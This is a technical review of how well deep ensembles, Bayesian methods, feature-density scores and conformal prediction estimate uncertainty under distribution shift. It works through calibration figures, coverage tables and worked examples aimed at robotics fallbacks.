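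Inaccurate networks disagree more because they make more mistakes, so the team divided the disagreement by the error rate. At equal accuracy, networks trained from separate starts still disagreed more than the variants did, and the difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Even so, the separately trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were independent, which means they share some errors. For example, two networks that are each right on 90% of images in ten classes, with independent errors, would disagree on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 = 18.9% of images.

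When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, which are not among their training classes, the entropy-based measure of disagreement was 0.384 for those trained from separate starts. It was about 0.15 for random directions and for copies from one training run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two bell curves. On corrupted photographs, the advantage of separate starts grew as the corruption got stronger. Averaging lowers confidence only where members prefer different classes, so an average over near-copies keeps most of the original network's overconfidence.

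*How Good is a Single Basin?*, a 2024 paper, notes that researchers commonly explain the success of ensembles this way. The evidence about variational inference is indirect, because Fort and colleagues took their bell curves from the weights that one training run passed through and did not fit a variational posterior. On corrupted data, they reported accuracy and Brier scores, which show that ensembles predicted better but do not measure calibration separately.

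### Underconfidence from averaging

Averaging calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble, because a plain average doesn't count agreement between independent networks as extra evidence. Suppose two classes are equally common and two networks each rely on a different clue. Each clue points to the right class 80% of the time, independently of the other, and each network gives that class a probability of 0.8, so both networks are calibrated. They agree on 68% of inputs, where the ensemble's confidence is 0.8 but its answer is right 94% of the time. On the other 32%, its confidence is 0.5 and it is right half the time. Overall, the ensemble is right on 80% of inputs with an average confidence of 70%.

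Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version for two classes. For a forecast p of an outcome Y that is 0 or 1, they define

$$D(p) = E\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and p(1 − p) is the squared error to expect if the forecast is right. D is therefore zero for a calibrated forecast and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of K members,

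$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} D(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} E\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr].$$

If every member is calibrated, the first sum is zero, and any disagreement makes D negative. In the example with two clues, the forecasts differ by 0.6 on 32% of inputs, so D is −½ × 0.32 × 0.36, or about −0.058.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) starts from the fact that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. It follows that if average confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is usually underconfident. Wu and Gales confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with networks of several designs.

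Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on the same dataset.

| CIFAR-100, unshifted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Ensemble of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 |

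Averaging improved calibration for the overconfident networks and worsened it for the calibrated ones. The bound from Wu and Gales explains much of the harm. With an ECE of 0.021, the scaled networks had an average confidence of at most about 73%. Their ensemble's average confidence could not exceed that, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by at least 5 points. Fitting the temperature after averaging avoids most of the problem.

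Some training methods make single networks underconfident before any averaging. Mixup, for example, trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) shows on artificial data that an ensemble of mixup-trained networks was confident only very close to the training examples. Averaging would also worsen the calibration of large pretrained models that are already underconfident.

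### What lower confidence does after a shift

If an ensemble is underconfident on familiar inputs, a shift can lower its accuracy somewhat before it becomes overconfident. Suppose a shift lowered the accuracy of the ensemble with two clues from 80% to 70% and left its confidence at 70%. Its average confidence would then match its accuracy, but only by coincidence, and a further loss of accuracy at the same confidence would make it overconfident.

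In the 2026 rerun by Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble's ECE under the strongest corruptions was about 12 percentage points lower than the single network's. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, the ensemble's lower confidence explains about 10 of those points, and its higher accuracy explains the other 2.

Rahaman and Thiery also measured how calibration changed with distance from the training data. They trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used features from a separate network to measure how far each test photograph was from the nearest training photograph. Predictions became more spread out with distance, but accuracy fell faster, so confidence rose relative to accuracy. This happened with every amount of mixup they tested.

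A shift does not always eliminate an ensemble's underconfidence. In another test, they trained with strong mixup on 1,000 photographs and added noise to the test photographs. Single networks had an ECE of 0.066 and the ensemble 0.151. A temperature fitted after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 0.017. The fitted temperatures in their experiments were consistently below 1, which raises confidence, so the ensemble must have been mostly underconfident despite the noise. The same correction would worsen the calibration of an ensemble that a shift makes overconfident. Correcting underconfidence on familiar data therefore also removes the margin that protects against overconfidence under shift.

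### Whether a larger network does as well

When an ensemble's members disagree, its Brier score is lower (better) than their average score. On any input, familiar or shifted, the ensemble's score equals that average minus the variance of the members' predictions. If one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their two-class Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, with an average of 0.82. The variance is 0.32, so the ensemble's score is 0.50. Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles have any further advantage under shift that a better single network would lack.

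Researchers tested the idea that ensemble members disagree more on shifted inputs because the training data constrain them less there. Disagreement did rise under shift, but so did each member's own uncertainty, so the researchers compared familiar and shifted photographs on which the members were equally uncertain on average. Disagreement was then almost the same for both groups, across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. By contrast, when they fitted an exact Gaussian process to a small artificial problem, its variance was much larger away from the data, even after a similar adjustment.

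The finding matters for a fallback trigger because new conditions seem to add little disagreement when each member is confident. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. But their shifted photographs all showed familiar classes, so the result does not contradict the strong disagreement that Fort and colleagues found on house numbers.

The most direct comparison was between an ensemble of four 18-layer networks and one wider 18-layer network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure. Both also improved on a single small network, mostly on the same photographs. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

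Abe and colleagues ran a larger analysis of 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set closely predicted accuracy on shifted photographs. Ensembles followed the same trend, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%, so they showed no special resistance to shift. They also had no advantage on log loss or the Brier score, and mixing networks of different designs did not create one.

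Calibration was harder to analyse in this way. A single network's ECE on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones, which agrees with the 2019 comparison. The team therefore used the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. On that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data. The relationship between calibration on familiar and shifted data was less regular than the one for accuracy, and on ImageNet the results split into two groups by network design.

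These results can be reconciled with the control by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling a network's filters did not match an ensemble. That control tested only one way of enlarging a network, and extra weights do not guarantee an ensemble's quality on familiar data. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that had already reached the same quality on such data. The shifts also differed, as Abe and colleagues' main results come from newly collected or differently sourced photographs, whereas the advantage of ensembles in 2019 was clearest under severe corruption.

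For an engineer, training the same network four more times is simple and usually helps, while finding a single network that performs as well may take a long search. Abe and colleagues still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, but they object to treating it as protection against distribution shift.

### Distance in feature space

A network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features. Several methods use these features to judge, in a single run of the network, whether an input resembles the training data. An input is probably unfamiliar if its features are far from those of every training example.

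This only works if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features, and ordinary training does not ensure that. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give an example of what they call feature collapse. Each input has two measurements, both usually between −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. A network can ignore the second measurement without losing accuracy. The input (1, 1000) then gets the same features as (1, 0), although nothing like it occurred in training, and no later step can recover the difference.

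Whether the network ought to react is a matter of judgement. If the second measurement is a patient's blood value, 1,000 should raise an alarm. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The labels do not distinguish these cases, so methods of this kind add a requirement of their own. For any two inputs x and x′, the features f should satisfy

$$c_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; c_2\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

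The lower bound keeps distinct inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

**DUQ.** Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification, replaces softmax with a separate score for each class c:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the running average of the transformed features of class c, n is the number of transformed features, and σ sets the scale. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per feature gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.09 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not add up to one, so an input can score near zero for every class.

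To discourage collapse, DUQ's training penalizes the network when its summed scores respond either too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. The penalty raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images and house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. DUQ took about a quarter of the ensemble's time per prediction, but the penalty made training almost as slow as training the ensemble and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for the penalty is speculative, because collapse remains mathematically possible. The method was also hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with the penalty did not produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

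**SNGP.** The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, from Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, preserves distances through the design of the network. It needs residual blocks, which add a correction g(h) to their input h instead of replacing it. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, then

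$$(1-c)\lVert h-h'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (h+g(h))-(h'+g(h'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

Spectral normalization keeps c small by rescaling each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch any input. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten blocks with c = 0.5 could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the variance of the Gaussian process's output grows with the distance between an input's features and those of the training examples. A larger variance lowers confidence, as in the Laplace approximation. On image and language tasks, Liu and colleagues found SNGP competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, and better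 than other single-network methods.

**DDU.** *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) keeps the softmax and adds a second score. After training a network with residual blocks and spectral normalization, the method fits one bell curve to the features of each class:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

Here z is the list of features, and π_c, μ_c and Σ_c are the frequency, mean and covariance of class c. A low density q(z) indicates an unfamiliar input, and a high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous one. A digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may therefore have high density and high entropy. Density-based uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should, but softmax entropy did not. In a network without residual connections, the density captured uncertainty poorly.

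### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Developers tested these methods mostly on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) also tested whether the scores separate right from wrong predictions on shifted inputs. They call this property calibration, but this report calls it ranking. DUQ and DDU scores are not probabilities, so ECE is meaningless for them unless they are first converted to probabilities.

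The table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The first two columns measure how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The other columns measure how well it separates right from wrong predictions, across all strengths of shift. DCU first trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same image, then fits bell curves to the network's features.

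| | Unfamiliar: house numbers | Unfamiliar: CIFAR-100 | Errors: corrupted CIFAR-10 | Errors: corrupted CIFAR-100 | Errors: simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax entropy | not reported | not reported | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
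| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.773 | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 | 0.750 | not tested |

DCU shows the difference between the two tasks most clearly. It was by far the best at recognizing unfamiliar images, but at finding errors it was only slightly better than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. SNGP was the best single-network method at finding errors, but it did worse than dropout and ensembles on corrupted photographs.

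In the driving test, networks labelled every pixel of simulated scenes. They were trained on midday scenes, then tested on scenes with a setting sun and increasing rain. DDU's score did slightly worse than chance in this test. SNGP and softmax entropy were practically equal, and dropout was worse than both, although Postels and colleagues say that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy.

Postels and colleagues attribute the poor results of density scores to the features, which contain much information irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. Rain may change the features of a road without making the road hard to recognize, while the network may still mislabel a cyclist whose features are ordinary. They also doubt that pixel distances between images mean much, since a passing cloud can change more pixels than a child stepping off the kerb. In a test on rotated digits, a stronger penalty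 in DUQ was associated with a worse ranking of errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU because it tested only the density, whereas the full method also uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguous inputs. DDU's results also varied with the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it was better than an ensemble at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.74, and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* found a similar advantage. Gustafsson and colleagues later tried feature densities on continuous predictions. A robot that uses feature density to detect unfamiliar scenes still needs another score to catch errors in familiar-looking ones.

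## 2023: natural shifts and continuous predictions

Many of a robot's predictions are numbers rather than labels, such as the distance to an obstacle, the position and orientation of an object, or the trajectory of a pedestrian over the next few seconds. Using these predictions safely requires an estimate of how large their errors may be. If a car is predicted to clear a cyclist by two metres, it can pass if the estimate is accurate to within half a metre, but not if it may be off by three. Before 2023, most comparisons of uncertainty methods under shift tested classifiers, and many relied on synthetic corruptions. Two studies from 2023 partly filled these gaps. One tested continuous predictions from images, and the other tested Bayesian methods and ensembles on natural shifts.

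### Intervals for unfamiliar images

Gustafsson and colleagues assembled eight datasets in which a network estimates one number from a small image. Two use computer-generated images, one for counting cells under a microscope and one for estimating the angle of a chair. The other six use real images, and four of these datasets are medical. The team also made two variants of each computer-generated dataset. In the "tails" variants, the test set includes numbers above and below the training range. In the "gap" variants, the training data leave out a middle range of numbers that appears in the test set.

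Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. The conformal method gives every prediction an interval of the same width. Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of the interval directly. A Gaussian network outputs a mean and a variance, and a Gaussian ensemble combines five such networks. A plain ensemble combines five networks that each output only a number, and the width of its interval depends on how much their outputs differ. The other five methods can also reject an image.

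The team then adjusted all the intervals on validation images, which came from the same source as the training images, so that exactly 90% of them contained the true value. If a method's original interval for image x runs from L(x) to U(x), the adjusted interval is

$$[\,L(x)-Q,\;\; U(x)+Q\,], \qquad E_i=\max\bigl(L(x_i)-y_i,\; y_i-U(x_i)\bigr).$$

$E_i$ is how far the true value $y_i$ of validation image i falls outside its interval, and is negative if $y_i$ falls inside. Q is the 90th percentile of the $E_i$ values. If Q = 0.5, an original interval of 40 to 42 degrees for a chair widens to 39.5 to 42.5 degrees.

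Without a shift, all five methods covered 90% to 91% of the true values. The team then trained networks on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200. Coverage fell to 59% for the Gaussian ensemble and to between 50% and 55% for the other four methods. About half of these test images lay outside the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% for images inside that range, the Gaussian ensemble covered about 27% of the true counts outside it, and the plain ensemble about 10%.

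Coverage was worse for the chairs. With training angles from 15 to 75 degrees and test angles from 0 to 90, the conformal intervals covered 62% of all test images, which by the same reasoning means about 5% of the chairs at unfamiliar angles. These intervals were 1.3 degrees wide at every angle. For a chair at an unfamiliar angle, a robot using them would have received a narrow interval that nearly always missed the true angle, and it could not have detected the error from the interval's width.

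Coverage fell each time the team widened the range of test values. Each increase added more unfamiliar images as well as more extreme ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of a larger share of unfamiliar images.

### Hearts, tissue and aerial photographs

On the six real datasets, none of the five methods reached 90%.

| Quantity and shift | Conformal | Quantile regression | Gaussian network | Plain ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
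|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size, new brain scans from the same collection | 89% | 88% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Wealth, satellite images of other African countries | 87% | 82% | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Size of skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 71% | 72% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Heart volume, contracted to filled hearts | 60% | 71% | 73% | 71% | 80% |
| Area of buildings, American cities to rural Austria | 64% | 76% | 70% | 77% | 81% |
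| Area of cell nuclei, tissue from another hospital | 84% | 68% | 59% | 81% | 55% |

The brain scans are nearly a control, because the team split one collection of scans at random. Average coverage across all six datasets fell short of 90% by about 10 percentage points for the plain ensemble, 11 for the Gaussian ensemble and 14 for the other three methods. Ensembles helped, but the choice of method mattered less than the dataset. Repeated runs differed by several points on some datasets, so small differences between columns mean little.

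The Gaussian ensemble had the highest coverage on three datasets and the lowest on the tissue images. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the tissue result. One clue in their tables is that the three methods with low coverage there all learn the width of their intervals from training data, whereas the conformal method uses a constant width and the plain ensemble bases its width on disagreement among its members. The team also used the Gaussian network's own variance to decide which images to refuse. A threshold that refused 5% of validation images refused only about 0.1% of the shifted tissue images, so a fallback triggered by that variance would almost never have activated. High variances were rarer on the shifted images, even though 41% of the network's intervals missed the true value.

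### Refusing unfamiliar images

Refusing images based on feature density worked better. The team fitted four bell curves to the Gaussian network's features for its training images and refused any image whose density was lower than that of 95% of the validation images.

| Gaussian network | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 89% | 54% |
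| Cells, gap | 66% | 89% | 49% |
| Chairs, tails | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Chairs, gap | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| Wealth | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% |
| Cell nuclei | 59% | 60% | 91% |

On computer-generated images, refusal almost completely restored coverage, and the network accepted roughly the share of images that lay within its training range. Refusal helped far less on real images. In the heart test, the network refused 29% of the images, yet only 75% of the intervals it still gave contained the true value. The figures imply that about 68% of the refused intervals also contained it, so low density was only weakly related to error. In the tails variant of the cells test, about 14% of the refused intervals contained the true value, compared with about 89% of the accepted ones.

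A second score, the distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space, even lowered coverage on the buildings from 70% to 65% while rejecting 16% of the images. The intervals for the rejected images must have contained the true value more often than those for the accepted images. Combining feature density with a Gaussian ensemble gave the most accurate coverage on average of the five methods that reject images, but it accepted the fewest images.

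Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of familiar images than bell curves fitted to features. Another explanation, consistent with Postels and colleagues' findings on classifiers, is that the computer-generated tests changed little except the quantity to be estimated, so an unfamiliar image was also one whose value the network had never learned to predict. Real images can be unfamiliar in many ways that do not affect the answer.

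### Why the conformal guarantee did not hold

Adjusting intervals by Q is itself a conformal procedure, so all five methods had a coverage guarantee until the shift broke exchangeability. The heart test shows the consequence most simply because its conformal interval has a constant width of about 47 millilitres. Errors exceeded half that width for 10% of predictions on contracted hearts and 40% on filled hearts. In a more extreme case from materials science, *SteelAgent* (2026) reports that the coverage of conformal intervals for the strength of steel fell 52 percentage points short of the 90% target on data from a new source. Its model used decision trees, but the guarantee fails in the same way for any model.

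Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long jet engines would last, with a target of 95% coverage. When they put all of an engine's measurements in either the training set or the calibration set, basic conformal intervals covered 96% on new engines. When they split individual measurements at random, coverage fell to 90%, because the calibration measurements came from engines the model had trained on, where its errors were smaller than on new engines. A robotics team that takes training and calibration images from the same drives would risk the same mistake.

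In their main experiment, Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. Under the soft shift, test conditions still overlapped with training conditions. The hard shifts included ship speeds and outdoor temperatures above the training range, a new type of engine fault, and an air sensor's first winter.

| Coverage, target 95% | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift |
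|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% |
| Conformal, constant width (decision trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |

The Gaussian process did best partly because its intervals were very wide. Under hard shift they averaged two thirds of the quantity's range, compared with 41% for the ensemble. A score that rewards coverage and penalizes width showed no consistent difference between the methods, although seven datasets give such a test little power. The only method that stayed near its target, a conformal method designed for shift, made no prediction for 85% of the inputs.

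The kind of shift made a larger difference. For methods that always answered, average coverage was 46% when inputs lay beyond the training range, and 81% when the inputs looked familiar but the rule linking them to the answer had changed. The second kind is still dangerous because it is hard to notice from the inputs. In one run on the air sensor, the ensemble's coverage was between 77% and 84% in each month from December to March, whereas methods had covered 93% to 97% of held-out data from before December.

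Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. As with the stopping distances earlier in the report, the members disagreed more where they were wrong, but not enough to account for the errors. Rescaling the intervals with labelled data from the new conditions, if available, could therefore correct much of the miscalibration. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a scale fitted on familiar data would help. Settings that improved a method's intervals on familiar data also tended to improve them under soft shift, but under hard shift the correlation was only 0.04. Their networks were small and trained on at most 3,000 rows of measurements, so the exact figures may not apply to networks that work from images.

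### Bayesian methods on natural shifts

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods and ensembles on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts from real applications. They measured calibration with a signed version of the ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

A negative value means overconfidence. Because the weighted group averages add up to the overall averages, the signed error equals accuracy minus average confidence, however the predictions are grouped. In the earlier worked example with an ECE of 0.07, the signed error is −0.07. It would be +0.01 if the less confident predictions had been underconfident by 10 points instead of overconfident by 10. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so Seligmann and colleagues report both measures. In most of their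 tests the two were nearly equal in size, which means the networks were overconfident, or underconfident, at almost every confidence level.

The table gives the signed error in percentage points on four of the shifted test sets. The networks had to identify animals photographed at new locations, land use in satellite images from other years, and the genetic treatment of cells in new laboratory batches, and to predict the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers. SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

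| | Animals | Land use | Cells | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −14.0 | −35.3 | −26.2 | −6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −13.8 | −34.9 | −28.8 | −1.9 |
| SWAG | −11.7 | −32.7 | −30.1 | +3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −5.2 | −44.9 | −9.9 | −6.7 |
| Last-layer variational inference | −9.3 | −29.3 | −4.5 | −15.4 |
| SNGP | −16.0 | −17.9 | −27.3 | −5.3 |
| Deep ensemble | −1.5 | −12.8 | −6.1 | −5.8 |
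| Ensemble of SWAG networks | −3.3 | −12.4 | −7.8 | +4.0 |

On the three image datasets, ensembles were clearly the best choice when accuracy mattered as well as calibration. For land use, a single network was right 51.8% of the time with an average confidence of about 87%. The ensemble was right 56.9% of the time with an average confidence of about 70%, so most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. Replacing the ordinary members with Bayesian ones added little. In the region where the networks were least accurate, the ensemble was still overconfident by 27 percentage points.

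The ranking of the single-network methods varied by dataset. The Laplace approximation was the best of them on animals and the worst on land use, where its accuracy also fell to 37%. Variational inference was well calibrated on the cells because its confidence was low enough to match its poor accuracy. It recognized only 3.8% of the treatments, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary network and 12.2% for the ensemble.

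Much of the overconfidence was already present on familiar data. There, the single network was overconfident by 10.4 points on animals, 23.2 on cells and 4.9 on reviews, and the shift added only 2 to 4 points. By comparison, the strongest synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 in the same study raised a single network's overconfidence from 4.5 to 21.7 points.

The wealth data, which both studies used, lead to a similar conclusion, that a correction fitted to familiar data seems to have mattered more than the choice of method on this mild shift. The two studies used different networks and measures, however. In the tests by Seligmann and colleagues, a single network's coverage was below target by an average of 38 points in unfamiliar countries and 35 points in familiar ones, across ten targets. Its intervals were based on a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the value reached in training, but its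 typical error in familiar countries was about 0.42. An ensemble fell short by 28 points in unfamiliar countries and 23 in familiar ones. Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted their methods on validation images, and coverage in unfamiliar countries was then between 82% and 87%, with a target of 90%.

Seligmann and colleagues also used the released samples from Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact Bayesian network, whose calibration on corrupted photographs had been unclear. Under the strongest corruptions, its ECE was 0.055, compared with 0.075 for a deep ensemble and 0.217 for a single network. However, its accuracy was only 59%, compared with 73% for the ensemble and 69% for the single network. It had been underconfident by 7 points on clean photographs, so some of its good calibration under shift came from starting with confidence that was too low, as with the underconfident ensembles in the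 previous section.

### Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

Ensembles did not help much on text. For the product reviews, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) DistilBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. An ensemble of five such networks raised accuracy from 65.5% to 65.9% and reduced overconfidence by only one point. In recognizing toxic comments, an ensemble of four was no better than one network on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. The ensemble was right 42% of the time on that group and overconfident by 35 points. The researchers picked the group for its low accuracy, so 35 points overstates the overconfidence on a typical group, but the comparison between the ensemble and the single network is fair.

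Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members of the text ensembles remained too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also started from shared weights, apart from a new last layer, and those ensembles improved a great deal. Training length is also an unlikely explanation, since the text networks had 84,000 updates on the comments, compared with 97,000 on the animal photographs. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

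No other method solved the problem on text. Variational inference in the last layer raised accuracy on the reviews to 69.5%, but more than doubled the overconfidence. SWAG halved the overconfidence on the worst group of comments, to 18 points, but made the network underconfident by 15 points over all comments. Raising its confidence to correct this would have made it more overconfident on the worst group.

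## 2019 to 2025: correcting confidence for new conditions

From 2019 onwards, researchers proposed many ways to adjust a model's confidence or intervals when conditions change. Besides labelled training data, all of them need either information from the new conditions or an assumption about them.

Imagine two worlds in which a robot has the same training data and meets the same new images, all of a kind that the training data don't cover. In world A, every new image shows an obstacle, and in world B, none does. Any method gives the same probabilities of an obstacle in both worlds because it has the same data. If these probabilities average s, the calibration error on the new images is 1 − s in world A and s in world B. The two errors add up to 1, so no method can keep both below one half. For example, a forecast of 0.9 is off by 0.1 in world A and 0.9 in world B, while a forecast of 0.5 is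 off by 0.5 in both.

The argument has an exception if calibration refers only to confidence in the predicted label. A robot could choose each label by coin toss and report 50% confidence, which would be calibrated in both worlds but useless. The two worlds also need not be equally plausible. An engineer may have good reason to believe that what looks like a pedestrian is still a pedestrian at night, but the images alone cannot confirm this. The remedies differ mainly in what they use instead of this belief.

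### Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions

Weighted conformal prediction works when the old data contain every kind of input found in the new conditions, though perhaps in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, also require the rule that connects inputs to answers to stay the same. Together, these conditions exclude the two worlds, because the calibration set already has labelled examples of everything the robot will meet. Each calibration example then gets the weight

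$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}.$$

The procedure changes ordinary split conformal prediction in only one respect:

1. Compute the model's error on every calibration example, and give each error its example's weight.
2. Add one infinite error, with the weight of the new input.
3. Go through the errors from smallest to largest until their weights reach a share 1 − α of the total.
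4. Report the prediction plus or minus the error at that point.

Suppose a robot's calibration set has 80 daytime images, all with errors below 1 centimetre, and 20 night images with errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 centimetres. With a 90% target, the ordinary method sets the interval from the 91st smallest error, which is 11 centimetres. The robot then starts working mostly at night, so 80% of its new images are night images. If errors at night are spread evenly between 0 and 20 centimetres, the interval covers 55% of the night images and only 64% of all images.

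With weights, a daytime image counts for 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a night image for 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 100 calibration weights add up to 100, and a new night image brings the total to 104, of which 90% is 93.6. The daytime errors contribute 20, and it takes 19 night errors to pass 93.6, so the interval grows to 19 centimetres either side. Coverage is now about 96%, above the target, because each night error weighs so much that the interval can grow only in coarse steps.

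A common formula for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 10,000/325, so the 100 images are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted ones. A smaller effective sample makes the achieved coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also notes.

The method also gives an infinite interval when it has too little relevant data to support a finite one. For example, if a new image has a weight of 12, the infinite error holds 12/112 of the total weight, which is more than 10%, so the interval becomes infinite. A robot could hand over control when this happens.

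Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input features. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some values of two features became more common, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Method and test data | Average coverage |
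|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal, shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted conformal, shifted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Weighted conformal, shifted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The researchers estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the new inputs. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With one type of classifier, the probability was sometimes exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so they capped the probability at 0.99. The cap keeps the weights finite, but it could also hide a real lack of overlap between the calibration inputs and the new ones.

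The test was favourable because there were few features and one of the two classifiers could represent the exact form of the shift. Estimating such a ratio for camera images is much harder. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable when it explains the whole change in the inputs. For the robot above, the time of day might work if its night images look the same as before and only their number has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar weighting for label shift, based on changes in how often each answer occurs.

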